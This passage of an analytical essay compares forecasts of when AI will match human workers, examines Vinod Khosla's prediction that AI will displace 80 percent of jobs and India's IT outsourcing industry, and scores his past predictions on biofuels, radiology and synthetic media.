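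So their disagreement is mostly about whether the shortage of chips and data will slow AI progress once AI can do the research. Erdil still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median estimate for when AI will be able to automate everything is 2040.

Khosla and Erdil could both be right, because AI could do 80 percent of jobs some years before it could do all of them. Erdil's 20 percent probability is for a much higher level of skill, and his 2040 date is for a much wider range of work, so neither is his estimate for Khosla's forecast.

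### Comparing the forecasts

The most carefully defined long-range forecast comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in April and May 2026. Participants forecast when most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI existed. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

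After adjusting for the chance that such AI never arrives this century, the expert forecasts imply roughly a 20 percent chance of it by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. These dates are late partly because the definition requires AI to be capable of every occupation. AI that excelled at accounting, law and engineering would still fall short if it couldn't do one other job, whereas it could meet Khosla's test without being able to do a fifth of jobs.

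| Forecaster and date | Milestone | When | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, February 2026 | AI able to do 80% of economically valuable jobs | About early 2028 | None given | No published model |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | About early 2028 | None given | His own judgment |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | AGI | By early 2031 | "Maybe" | His own judgment |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including assembling a model car | 2029; 2033 | 25%; 50% | Combined public forecasts |
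| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2039; 2050 | 25%; 50%, if it happens before 2100 | Survey |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as the expert panel | 2047 | 50%, if it happens before 2100 | Survey |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | During 2027 | More likely than not | METR's report, trends and simulations |
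| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Same as the row above |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 | A single date | Forecasting group's judgment |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% | Expects AI to automate its own research |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% | Doubts that software alone is enough |
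| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | His own judgment |

The survey is older than METR's report and the OpenAI figures, and its panel may already have been too cautious. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would finish 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability. An early version of Claude Mythos reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

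Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader could have done well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. If the same rule worked for an investor's two-year forecast, AI would pass Khosla's test between early 2028 and early 2032. That range includes 2030, the date he usually gives, but a rule that worked for short predictions over one period may not work for longer ones.

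A deliberate slowdown could make all the near-term forecasts wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures partly to help AI companies agree on limits, and has proposed that they stop at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports developing shared measures for this purpose. Khosla stated no exception for such a pause, so his date would still be wrong if companies held back their research and AI missed the 80 percent mark.

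If AGI doesn't arrive within two years, it will be hard to say how wrong Khosla was, because he attached no probability to his forecast. If he thought AGI was 95 percent likely, he made a serious mistake, but if he thought it was 55 percent likely, he should have expected such forecasts to be wrong almost half the time. He also published no model, so nobody can check which of his assumptions failed. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, could see that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and it changed its dates within a week of METR's report.

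## How AI capability turns into lost jobs

Those forecasters were predicting what AI will be able to do, not when people will lose their jobs. Khosla's forecasts are also about ability, though reporters often present them as forecasts of unemployment. Munis (2026) fairly summarized Khosla's view that 80 percent of jobs will be "AI-capable, and open to potential displacement" by 2030, but the article's headline was *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*.

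A capable system puts people out of work only if it costs less than they do, including the cost of its mistakes. Existing contracts also have to run out, somebody has to reorganize the work, and the law has to allow the change. Even then, jobs disappear only if lower prices don't lead customers to buy much more. Outsourcing is the best industry to watch for this, because Khosla has made a specific forecast about it and the companies publish their revenue and staff numbers every quarter.

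### The outsourcing forecast

In September 2025, Khosla told a group of Indian startup founders that AI would replace all BPO and IT services within five years (Kannan, 2025, *AI will replace India's IT & BPO roles in five years*). At the Delhi summit, he said outsourcing might be "gone by 2030" (Business Today, 2026, *Vinod Khosla warns AI could completely wipe out India's IT outsourcing industry*).

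His main reason is that a client can drop a contractor without upsetting its own staff, which has more to do with office politics than with technology. The people who lose their jobs work for another company, often in another country, so hardly anyone in the client's offices has a reason to object.

Khosla also said the outsourcing industry might last longer because clients will honor multi-year contracts, which is partly why he gave a range of 2027 to 2035 for the actual replacement. The companies could also survive by selling a different service. In Digital Watch's transcript, he calls them "totally cooked" unless they do something new, and says he has advised their chief executives to help other companies apply AI. He said that even big American companies lack that skill, and that Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia are huge markets for it. He told Mattoo that India could be the world's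 largest exporter of AI-based goods and services in about 15 years.

On Nikhil Kamath's podcast in 2025, Khosla explained that by "disappear" he meant "transform radically", which is a much weaker forecast. If Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, had 300,000 people installing AI agents in 2031 instead of maintaining software, it would have changed radically, but most of its staff would still have jobs. The literal forecast is more useful to test because it is hard to imagine any result that would prove the weaker one wrong. If "almost completely disappear" means a 95 percent fall in five years, the industry has to shrink by about 45 percent a year.

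### Cost

*Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and at pennies with an AI. If a person costs $5 a call, an AI costs 10 cents, and the AI has to pass 40 percent of calls to a person, the average call costs $2.10 ($0.10 + 0.4 × $5), less than half the old price. So an AI can be fairly unreliable and still save money, provided it recognizes the calls it can't handle.

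Unnoticed mistakes are more expensive. If the AI gave one extra caller in 50 a wrong answer that cost the company $200 to fix, that would add $4 to the average call, which is more than the saving. This may be one reason why some companies, according to the essay, soon rehired the call center workers they had dismissed. The essay also says that customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

In IT services, the savings have appeared first as lower prices. C. Vijayakumar, HCLTech's chief executive, told investors that a deal once worth $100 million might now bring in about $80 million. Kashish's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model* collects this and similar remarks from IT companies' earnings calls. Infosys's chief financial officer said competition would force the company to pass most productivity gains on to clients.

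Jobs can also be lost in a different way from the one Khosla describes. The client keeps the contractor, and the contractor uses AI to do the work with fewer people. Vijayakumar said HCLTech had "released" a good number of people because of higher productivity. He said it could not easily find other work for all of them because automation was taking over some entry-level tasks. Workers can therefore lose their jobs while their employer survives or does well.

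### Contracts

Suppose every client has a five-year contract and a fifth of the contracts expire each year. If AI became good enough in early 2028 and every client switched at its next renewal, 60 percent of the contracts would have ended by early 2031 and all of them by early 2033. If AI became good enough only in early 2031, at the end of the five years Khosla gave in Delhi, the last contracts would end in early 2036.

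That is close to the far end of Khosla's range, so he seems to be about right on the effect of contracts. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement that the industry could be gone by 2030. For the last five-year contract to end by December 2030, clients would have had to start switching at the end of 2025.

Real contracts vary in length, and some savings arrive before a contract ends. Vijayakumar said HCLTech was asking clients to let it use its AI tools on their work, although this would reduce its revenue. A contractor that makes this offer may keep the client, but it also gives up some of the contract's protection.

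### Reorganizing the work

On 17 February, the day after Khosla's interview appeared, Infosys co-founder and chairman Nandan Nilekani told investors why big companies are slow to use AI. According to the transcript, Infosys' *Investor AI Day 2026* (2026), he said that "the technology is far ahead of its deployment" and called the difference the deployment gap.

A large company may still depend on mainframes from the 1960s, Nilekani said, with newer systems built on top and no documents explaining how they fit together. Many such companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their technology budgets on maintenance. When an old system fails, some of them have to call in a programmer in their seventies from Phoenix or Florida because nobody else understands it. Nilekani argued that most talk about AI's productivity concerns writing software from scratch, which is far easier than changing an old system.

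He compared AI in business to self-driving cars. The American military's research agency held its first race for them in 2004, and more than 20 years later they operate in only a few cities, because every city and road is different.

Infosys sells help with these problems, so Nilekani has a commercial reason to stress them, just as Khosla has holdings in firms that sell AI workers. Nilekani also weakened his own argument by telling the investors that AI had made it possible to modernize old systems quickly and cheaply. If he is right, the cleanup that is supposed to keep Infosys busy will take less time and fewer people than before.

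Khosla and Nilekani agree more than the headlines suggest. Khosla told the founders in September that every company in the world could operate with half the people, "but they don't know how to do it". Nilekani would presumably say that companies hire Infosys because they lack this knowledge.

### Law and demand

The law should delay job losses in outsourcing less than in many other kinds of work, because nobody needs a license to reset a password or process an invoice. Doctors and lawyers do need licenses, and Munis reports that New York legislators were advancing a bill in March that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice. If outsourcing jobs last until 2035, medical and legal jobs may last longer, even if AI is equally good at all of them.

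How customers respond to lower prices could matter more than the law. If AI lets each worker do twice as much, companies need half as many workers for the same amount of work, but they still need all their workers if lower prices lead customers to buy twice as much. The table applies this arithmetic to the productivity gains Khosla and HCLTech have described. Kannan quotes Khosla as saying that productivity would improve "from 5 per cent to 500 per cent" and that 80 percent of people could be replaced. These figures are consistent if he meant that productivity would rise to as much as five times the old level.

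| Claim | Output per worker | Jobs lost if demand stays the same | Extra demand needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla's low figure | 1.05 times | 5% | 5% |
| HCLTech's $100 million deals now at $80 million | 1.25 times | 20% | 25% |
| Khosla's companies with half the people | 2 times | 50% | 100% |
| Khosla's high figure | 5 times | 80% | 400% |

The HCLTech row assumes that labor falls as much as the price. Vijayakumar said that reaching the old total now takes at least 25 to 30 percent more sales effort, which is about what the table implies.

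A 400 percent increase in demand within a few years would be extraordinary, but a 25 percent increase is quite possible. According to research described in Fortune (2026), machine translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labor, because AI makes it easier for people in one country to serve customers in another.

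Demand for software can probably grow more than demand for customer support. Nilekani expects companies to build many programs they used to buy, because building them has become so easy. But the LessWrong essay argues that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed, and few people would phone their bank five times as often if its costs fell. On this reasoning, BPO is in more danger than IT services, though Khosla gives both five years.

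### The industry's replies and its figures

Ashok Soota, the founder of the IT services company Happiest Minds, answered Khosla in a letter printed in full in DQI's *Ashok Soota rebuts Vinod Khosla's claim on IT services and BPO roles* (2026). Soota argued that technology has always created new opportunities and that businesses will still need somebody to adapt AI to their industries. For example, he said AI was widening the range of research his medical charity could do, which increased the market for IT services. At the summit, Vijayakumar called fears for the industry overdone and said that AI in a big company is "not plug-and-play", according to Ismail's *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve* (2026), written for HCLTech's own website. In a company statement, Infosys quoted Nilekani as saying that IT services companies would be even more important in the AI era.

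Nasscom, the industry's trade association, responded in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) with estimates that Indian technology revenue rose 6.1 percent to $315 billion in the year to March 2026, while the workforce grew 2.3 percent. Outlook Business puts the workforce at 5.95 million people. But Business Standard reported that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that companies were hiring fewer new graduates and that revenue was growing faster than staff numbers.

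IT services and business process work, the industries Khosla said would disappear, bring in $208 billion of Nasscom's $315 billion total. Nasscom attributes growth mainly to two other kinds of work, engineering research and the offices that foreign companies run for themselves in India. If an American bank cancels an outsourcing contract and hires some of the same people for its own office in Hyderabad, the outsourcing company loses the work, but the Indian technology workforce may not shrink.

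The latest company results are more directly relevant and show that the industry has almost stopped growing. Infosys had 332,542 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026). That was 1.4 percent more than in June but only 0.16 percent more than a year earlier. The increase since June probably means little. Industry adviser Ramkumar Ramamoorthy said in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that companies usually bring in new graduates at that time of year.

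Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the industry's largest company, had 598,056 employees on the same date, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Its share price had fallen by more than a third since January. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reported that quarterly revenue, adjusted for exchange rates, grew 2.3 percent at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro. Infosys cut its growth forecast for the year to between 1 and 2 percent.

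The older business appears to be shrinking despite that small overall growth. Infosys said that AI work had grown 29 percent in a quarter to reach 10.5 percent of revenue. If total revenue went from 100 to 101.2, AI revenue rose from about 8.2 to 10.6, and all other revenue fell from 91.8 to 90.6, a drop of 1.3 percent in three months, or about 5 percent a year. The estimate covers only one quarter, and Infosys decides what to count as AI revenue. But the bank BNP Paribas saw the same pattern across 15 companies, where AI work was growing while older contracts were shrinking because clients demanded their share of the savings, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026).

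Vijayakumar's long-term estimate is similar. He expects AI to disrupt about 40 percent of the industry, and that part to shrink by 3 to 5 percent a year for a few years. At 5 percent a year, it would lose 23 percent of its revenue in five years, or 9 percent of the whole industry's revenue. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, is gloomier about jobs. In its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), prepared with Nasscom and the consulting firm BCG, it warns that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031, though it could also gain up to 4 million. Losing 1.5 million jobs, about a quarter of the workforce, would be a terrible blow to India, but most of the industry would remain.

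A steady 45 percent annual decline would already have removed almost a third of the industry by the end of September, and nothing like that has happened. Khosla could reply that he never promised a steady decline, and that big changes begin before everybody can see them. But if the industry stays level until early 2028, it would then have to shrink by 63 percent a year to lose 95 percent by early 2031, and in the simple example only 60 percent of contracts would expire in that time. The literal forecast is therefore very unlikely to come true. A long squeeze has already begun, with older work shrinking by a few percent a year and fewer openings for graduates.

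Revenue could recover even if jobs do not. TCS plans to build data centers with a gigawatt of capacity, compared with about 1.4 gigawatts in all of India in early 2026, according to Kashish. Data centers can bring in a lot of revenue with very few employees, so TCS might comfortably stay in business past Khosla's deadline even if many of its programmers lost their jobs.

### Call centers and office jobs elsewhere

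Call center employment has started to fall worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009 that the firm examined, only the most recent eight ended with fewer staff than a year earlier.

This is a real change of direction, and it coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused. The fall is also slow. At about 2 percent a year, call centers would lose roughly another tenth of their jobs by early 2031.

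The Philippines' outsourcing industry, one of the world's largest, is still adding workers. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The employment figure includes office work besides call centers and predates the large improvements in AI during 2026.

Call-center jobs could decline globally while growing in the Philippines. If AI makes it easier to serve American customers from Manila, as Harrington's argument suggests, the same software could eliminate a job in Ohio and create one in the Philippines. The Philippines would benefit only until the software could handle the calls by itself.

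Axios (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap came from people employers never hired, and they named AI as a possible cause.

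The 1.5 million figure includes jobs that were never created, so it depends on how fast one assumes white-collar work would otherwise have grown. The decline also began when AI could do far less office work than it can now, which suggests that something else, such as high interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic, caused at least the early part. Still, one would expect AI to reduce job creation first, since not hiring a graduate is even easier for an employer than dropping a contractor.

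Research on programmers helps explain why large gains in speed have led to small changes in employment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they submitted, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them. But developers ordered to double a number may split their work into smaller pieces, and a company with such a strict target is not typical.

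MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If demand stayed the same, a 180 percent gain would let a company cut its programmers by 64 percent (1 − 1/2.8), while a 30 percent gain would let it cut them by 23 percent. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, so the smaller figure is the better guide to job losses until AI takes over more of that work.

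### Could a breakthrough cause sudden job losses?

Narayanan thinks delays like these will last. In his keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul in July, he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution but to spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did.

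Narayanan's main example was electricity. After the principles of electromagnetism were discovered, inventors had to turn them into useful products, and businesses had to adopt those products. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their factories around them. Similarly, even when a new AI model can run a payroll, a company still has to end its contract with its payroll provider, sort out its old computer systems and get its managers to trust the results.

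His framework applies unless something makes the future very different from the past, such as AI that keeps improving itself. He argues that even this would not end all jobs suddenly, but he expects jobs to change radically.

The best reply is that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do all the work of adopting them, such as redesigning factories to use electric motors. A sufficiently good AI agent could read a client's undocumented code, connect itself to the old systems, test the result and fix what went wrong, which is much of the work that Nilekani says is holding companies back.

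Outsourced work might hardly need redesigning. An outsourced worker already receives requests through a computer and sends back answers or files, so an AI agent with the same access could take over without the client changing anything. Jobs could also disappear before old companies adapt, since a new competitor with few employees could take their customers. Khosla has predicted that some of the biggest American companies will decline rapidly for this reason. AI is also spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Nilekani told investors that the internet took more than ten years to reach a billion users, while AI took only a couple, because people already had the internet and smartphones.

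This reply is convincing about delays that consist of technical work. It is much weaker about contracts, licensing laws and customers who insist on talking to a person, because a more capable AI can't remove those by itself. Narayanan is therefore probably right that the losses won't be sudden. But his argument is much less reassuring about losses spread over five or eight years, which could still be very painful, especially in a country with nearly six million technology workers. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research also makes his exception harder to set aside than it was in July.

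### Politics and Khosla's remedies

Khosla considers politics a bigger obstacle than any of these delays. According to Munis, he said in Washington in March that he expected fear of AI to be the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. He also predicted "massive job dislocation" and said he didn't know whether new kinds of jobs would replace the old ones.

His first remedy is to provide the free AI doctors, tutors and farm advisers he described in Delhi before AI threatens people's work. He wants the Indian government to offer them through Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, much as it already supports digital payments. He told Mattoo that some of these services could be free by 2030. He expects that as AI makes more services almost free, governments will be able to guarantee everyone a much higher minimum standard of living, even with far fewer jobs.

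Free services would greatly help a farmer who has never had a good doctor nearby. They would help less for a family that loses a call center salary, because the family would still have to buy food and pay rent. Voters could also easily welcome AI doctors and still try to ban AI that would take their own jobs.

Khosla's second remedy, which he also argued for in the essay *Refounding America*, is to tax capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, at the same rates as wages. The United States taxes these gains at lower rates than wages if the owner has held the assets for more than a year. Khosla expects AI to shift income from workers to owners, and sees no reason to keep the lower rates once that happens. His change would raise the top federal rate on these gains from 20 to 37 percent, so the tax on a $10 million gain would rise from $2 million to about $3.7 million for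 an investor paying the top rate.

He would use the money to end federal income tax for people earning less than $100,000 a year, starting in 2030. He says this would free 125 million people from the tax without reducing total revenue. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the change would affect Khosla himself. Fortune (2026) later noted a strong overlap between his ideas and OpenAI's proposals for taxes and the social safety net.

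It is uncertain whether the plan would pay for itself. Investors owe tax on a gain only when they sell, so a higher rate would encourage many to delay selling. But if AI makes shares far more valuable, there will be more gains to tax. Senator Maria Cantwell, who appeared with Khosla in Washington, supported giving people AI health tools soon but was reluctant to take on the tax code, saying Congress was better at handling near-term issues.

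Even if Congress agreed, an income tax exemption would mainly help people who still had jobs, since people with no income owe no income tax. The plan would also do nothing for a programmer in Bengaluru whose American client had switched to AI, because the client's shareholders would pay their extra tax to the US government. India would have to fund the programmer's free doctor some other way.

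## Khosla's past predictions and his financial interests

Khosla has not published a model to support his dates, so people who accept them are mostly trusting his judgment. His public record includes one impressive prediction about AI and some expensive mistakes about fuel. His firm owns part of OpenAI, so he makes money when investors expect powerful AI soon.

### Doctors and teachers

Khosla hurt his knee skiing at the end of 2011, and his doctors disagreed about the treatment, according to *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (Rajvanshi, 2024). In January 2012, he predicted in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* that within 10 to 15 years his phone would give him a medical opinion "far more accurate than the one I get today from the average physician". He assumed that investment would continue and that the American Medical Association would not block the technology.

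This is his best prediction. When he wrote the essay, the most famous AI was IBM's Watson, which had recently won a television quiz. The prediction covers 2022 to 2027, and Microsoft's diagnostic system has already beaten generalist physicians, though only with simulated patients.

His bigger claim was that a world mostly without average doctors was "more likely than not". That is one of the few times he has given anything like a probability, but he didn't say when it would happen.

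The 80 percent figure came later that year, and people disagreed from the start about what it measured. Davis Liu, a primary care doctor who heard Khosla speak in August, published an account under a headline saying technology would replace 80 percent of doctors. In December, Khosla applied the figure to doctors' work in *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do* and said only that this would happen "eventually". The title of his slides, *2030: 20% doctor included?*, suggests 2030. But in 2023 he told Semafor that the January essays were his "25-year forecast", which would put the date at 2037.

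In his companion essay on schools, *Will We Need Teachers or Algorithms?*, Khosla (2012) gave an even wider range, asking whether the world could do without teachers in their traditional role "within a decade or two or three", or between 2022 and 2042. He added that "timing is always far off" and that technologists overestimate the near term, which is a good reason to be careful with any two-year forecast, including the one attributed to him.

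### Radiologists

Khosla was more definite about radiologists. In a 2017 podcast, he said AI would make them obsolete within five years, according to *Venture capitalist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In Toronto in 2019, he said that anyone still practicing radiology in ten years would be "killing patients every day".

The first deadline passed in 2022. *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (Radiology Business) reports that the United States had 38,306 practicing radiologists that year, about 12 percent more than in 2010. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that in March 2026 employers had about 4,333 openings, which took an average of 130 days to fill.

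No AI could do a radiologist's general reading work in 2022, so Khosla's forecast was wrong about capability as well as employment. He could object that employment is the wrong test because he was predicting what AI could do. Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so even a perfect AI would leave radiologists with work.

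Radiologists' caseloads also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans faster and cheaper to produce. An increase of that size turns eight hours of work into ten. Rad AI, a company in Khosla's portfolio, sells software that drafts the conclusions of reports, but this saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift, less than the two hours added. Rad AI's co-founder, Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of replacing the profession "didn't really make sense to begin with". Chang sells to radiologists, so he has a commercial reason to reassure them.

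The 2019 forecast isn't due until June 2029, but taken literally it is extreme. Chang used to read 150 to 200 scans a night. A radiologist with that workload would kill a patient every day only if about one scan in 150 to 200 led to a death that AI would have prevented. AI could become much better than radiologists without preventing nearly that many deaths.

### Synthetic media

Khosla told Semafor that by 2014 he could see that AI would generate most media, and that his firm's 2017 fundraising deck used the term "synthetic media" for what became image generators such as DALL-E. The wording comes from his own recollection six years later. He also said that around 2018 his firm invested in Splash, an Australian startup whose founder wanted AI to write, play and sing a top-ten hit. He clearly took the idea seriously well before most people had seen an AI-generated picture. He was right about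 the direction, but he gave no date by which AI would generate most media.

He did give a date for music, saying in 2019, "I actually think 10 years from now, you won't be listening to music", as quoted in a headline on Ludwig Van, a classical music site. He expected AI to instead generate custom equivalents of songs for each listener.

When Khosla looked back at his predictions on X around the end of 2025, he described this one as saying that AI would "play a big role in entertainment and design", according to The American Bazaar. His evidence was Xania Monet, an AI-made R&B singer who had reached a Billboard radio chart. That is a success for AI music, but a song that a radio station plays to everybody is nearly the opposite of what he predicted in 2019.

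### Biofuels

Khosla's most precise old forecasts are about ethanol. In May 2006, he told a Senate committee that ethanol could replace most of the gasoline in American cars and light trucks (Khosla, 2006, *Testimony of Vinod Khosla*). He gave the timeframe as 25 years in two places and 20 in another. The 20-year period ended in May 2026, and ethanol still makes up only about a tenth of the gasoline Americans buy.

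A year later he made more specific forecasts that relied on cellulosic ethanol, which comes from wood, grass and plant waste instead of corn kernels. Khosla (2007), in *Statement of Vinod Khosla to Committee on Finance*, expected cost-effective production in 2009 and a wholesale price of $1 a gallon within a decade. He calculated that the United States could make 39 billion gallons of biofuel in 2017 from 19 million acres. That is about 2,050 gallons an acre, roughly five times the corn yield he had given the Senate in 2006, so most of the fuel would have had to be cellulosic ethanol.

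American plants made fewer than two million gallons of cellulosic biofuel in 2015, according to *A Biofuel Dream Gone Bad* (Fehrenbacher, 2015). The main problem was that the technology didn't work well enough, though Khosla also didn't get all the subsidies and mandates he had asked Congress for.

KiOR, which his firm helped start in 2007, is the clearest example. It used a catalyst to turn wood chips into a substitute for crude oil. When it went public in 2011, it said it had achieved a yield of 67 gallons of fuel per ton of dry wood, enough to eventually make fuel for $1.80 a gallon. Its plants routinely produced between 20 and 40 gallons per ton. One engineer found a yield of 22 gallons. At that yield, fuel would have cost about $5.50 a gallon, assuming each ton cost the same to process regardless of yield.

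KiOR's factory in Columbus, Mississippi, also had trouble with its conveyor and with a tarlike substance that jammed its cleaning systems. The company spent more than $600 million, took in $2.3 million in revenue and filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. It had repaid only $6 million of a $75 million loan from the state. Khosla Ventures had invested nearly $160 million, much of it Khosla's own money.

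In 2016, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged KiOR and its former chief executive, Fred Cannon, with failing to disclose that the 67-gallon figure relied on technologies still under development (*Mard, Inc. f/k/a KiOR, Inc, et al*). Both settled without admitting or denying the charges. The commission did not charge Khosla in that case, but Mississippi and KiOR's shareholders sued him. He denied any fraud.

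KiOR's troubles are a better guide to Khosla's forecasts about robots than to those about office software. A robot that works in a demonstration may fail in a busy kitchen, just as a chemical process that works in a laboratory may fail in a factory processing wet wood, whereas a company can fix a program and release it the same day. Still, the 2007 forecast resembles the one from February 2026 in an important way, because both times Khosla thought the technology was two years from being good enough.

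### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Due | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol replaces most American gasoline (2006) | 2026 or 2031 | Right | Far too large | First date missed |
| Cost-effective cellulosic ethanol (2007) | 2009 | Very little progress | Far too large | Missed |
| AI gives better medical opinions than the average doctor (2012) | 2022–2027 | Right | Right in simulations | Right |
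| Schools no longer need teachers in their traditional role (2012) | 2022–2042 | Right | Far too large so far | Open |
| Data science and software do more for medicine than all biological sciences (2013) | 2023 | Right | Too large | Missed |
| AI generates most media (2014–2017) | No date | Right | Open | Cannot be scored |
| Radiologists obsolete (2017) | 2022 | Right about AI, wrong about jobs | Far too large | Missed |
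| People no longer listen to music (2019) | 2029 | Right about AI-made music | Far too large so far | Open |

Khosla's 2013 prediction, which he recalled in the thread on X, failed because software did nothing for medicine over the following decade comparable to the Covid-19 vaccines.

Khosla is usually right about where a technology is going but too optimistic about how far it will get by a given date. He missed all four single-year deadlines that have passed. His one clear success had a five-year window that began a decade after he made the prediction. These eight predictions are a small, non-random sample, but they are a reason to trust his two-year forecasts less than his general view of AI.

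Other choices would change the score. The 80 percent claim about doctors may soon count as a failure if it was due in 2030, but it can't be judged yet if the deadline is 2037. A prediction with a window of two decades is also very hard to get wrong. Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, gave Ray Kurzweil 7 percent for accuracy and found most of Jacque Fresco's predictions too far in the future to judge. Luu also found that Kurzweil had a habit of "optimistic 'rounding up' of facts", which describes well how Khosla treated the music prediction.

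Successful predictions also get more attention than failed ones. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin billionaire Khosla's AI forecast nears reality* called the forecasts in his thread "largely successful". Neither that article nor The American Bazaar's mentions ethanol or the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete. Khosla did admit that his forecast of a billion people programming in ordinary language hadn't come true yet.

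Khosla has long cited past successes to support new forecasts. In his 2007 testimony, he told senators that he had warned newspaper companies about the internet in 1996, and that telephone companies had laughed at the idea of nearly free long-distance calls. Both predictions were correct, but he was later wrong about ethanol.

### Why good investors can be bad forecasters

Khosla's wealth doesn't prove that he predicts well, because a venture investor can be wrong most of the time and still get rich. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Ninety fail completely, nine return $3 million each and one returns $200 million. The fund gets back $227 million, more than double the $100 million it invested.

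Khosla wrote in December 2012 that most investments in medical technology would lose money, but that a few successes would more than make up for the losses. He says in Advanced Biofuels USA's *Betting on Green*, "I've had many more failures than successes in my life."

OpenAI is the extreme case. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in 2019 for 5 percent of the company. By late February 2026, estimates of OpenAI's value ranged from $730 billion to $840 billion, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). Later investments must have diluted the firm's stake, but even a remaining 1 percent would be worth at least $7.3 billion, which is 146 times the original investment and about 45 times what the firm invested in KiOR.

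If Khosla had foreseen a payoff of 146 times his money, the bet would have been worth making at any chance of success above about 0.7 percent. So he could have invested while thinking OpenAI would almost certainly fail. He told Semafor that with such investments "the probability of success almost doesn't matter", because an investor can lose only the original stake. That reasoning is sensible for an investor, but a forecaster is supposed to get the probability right.

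An investor can profit even from a wrong forecast if enough people believe it for a while. In 2011, after KiOR and two other biofuel companies in his portfolio had gone public, Khosla said the portfolio contained about $1 billion in "liquid profits". A fund that sold its shares then would have made a large profit, even though the technology later failed.

### What Khosla owns

OpenAI is the most valuable of Khosla's known AI holdings. Business Insider reported that Khosla Ventures invested in it again in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, while Khosla described AI as being in a "hype cycle" but made an exception for OpenAI.

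His firm's portfolio has 450 companies, according to MIT CSAIL's *Khosla Ventures*. They include Sword Health, which uses AI in physical therapy, and Distyl, which builds AI systems for big companies. The firm has also invested in Curai Health, which is developing an AI doctor, and Replit, whose AI agents write software. In his thread, Khosla cited Curai, Sword and Replit as evidence that his predictions were coming true.

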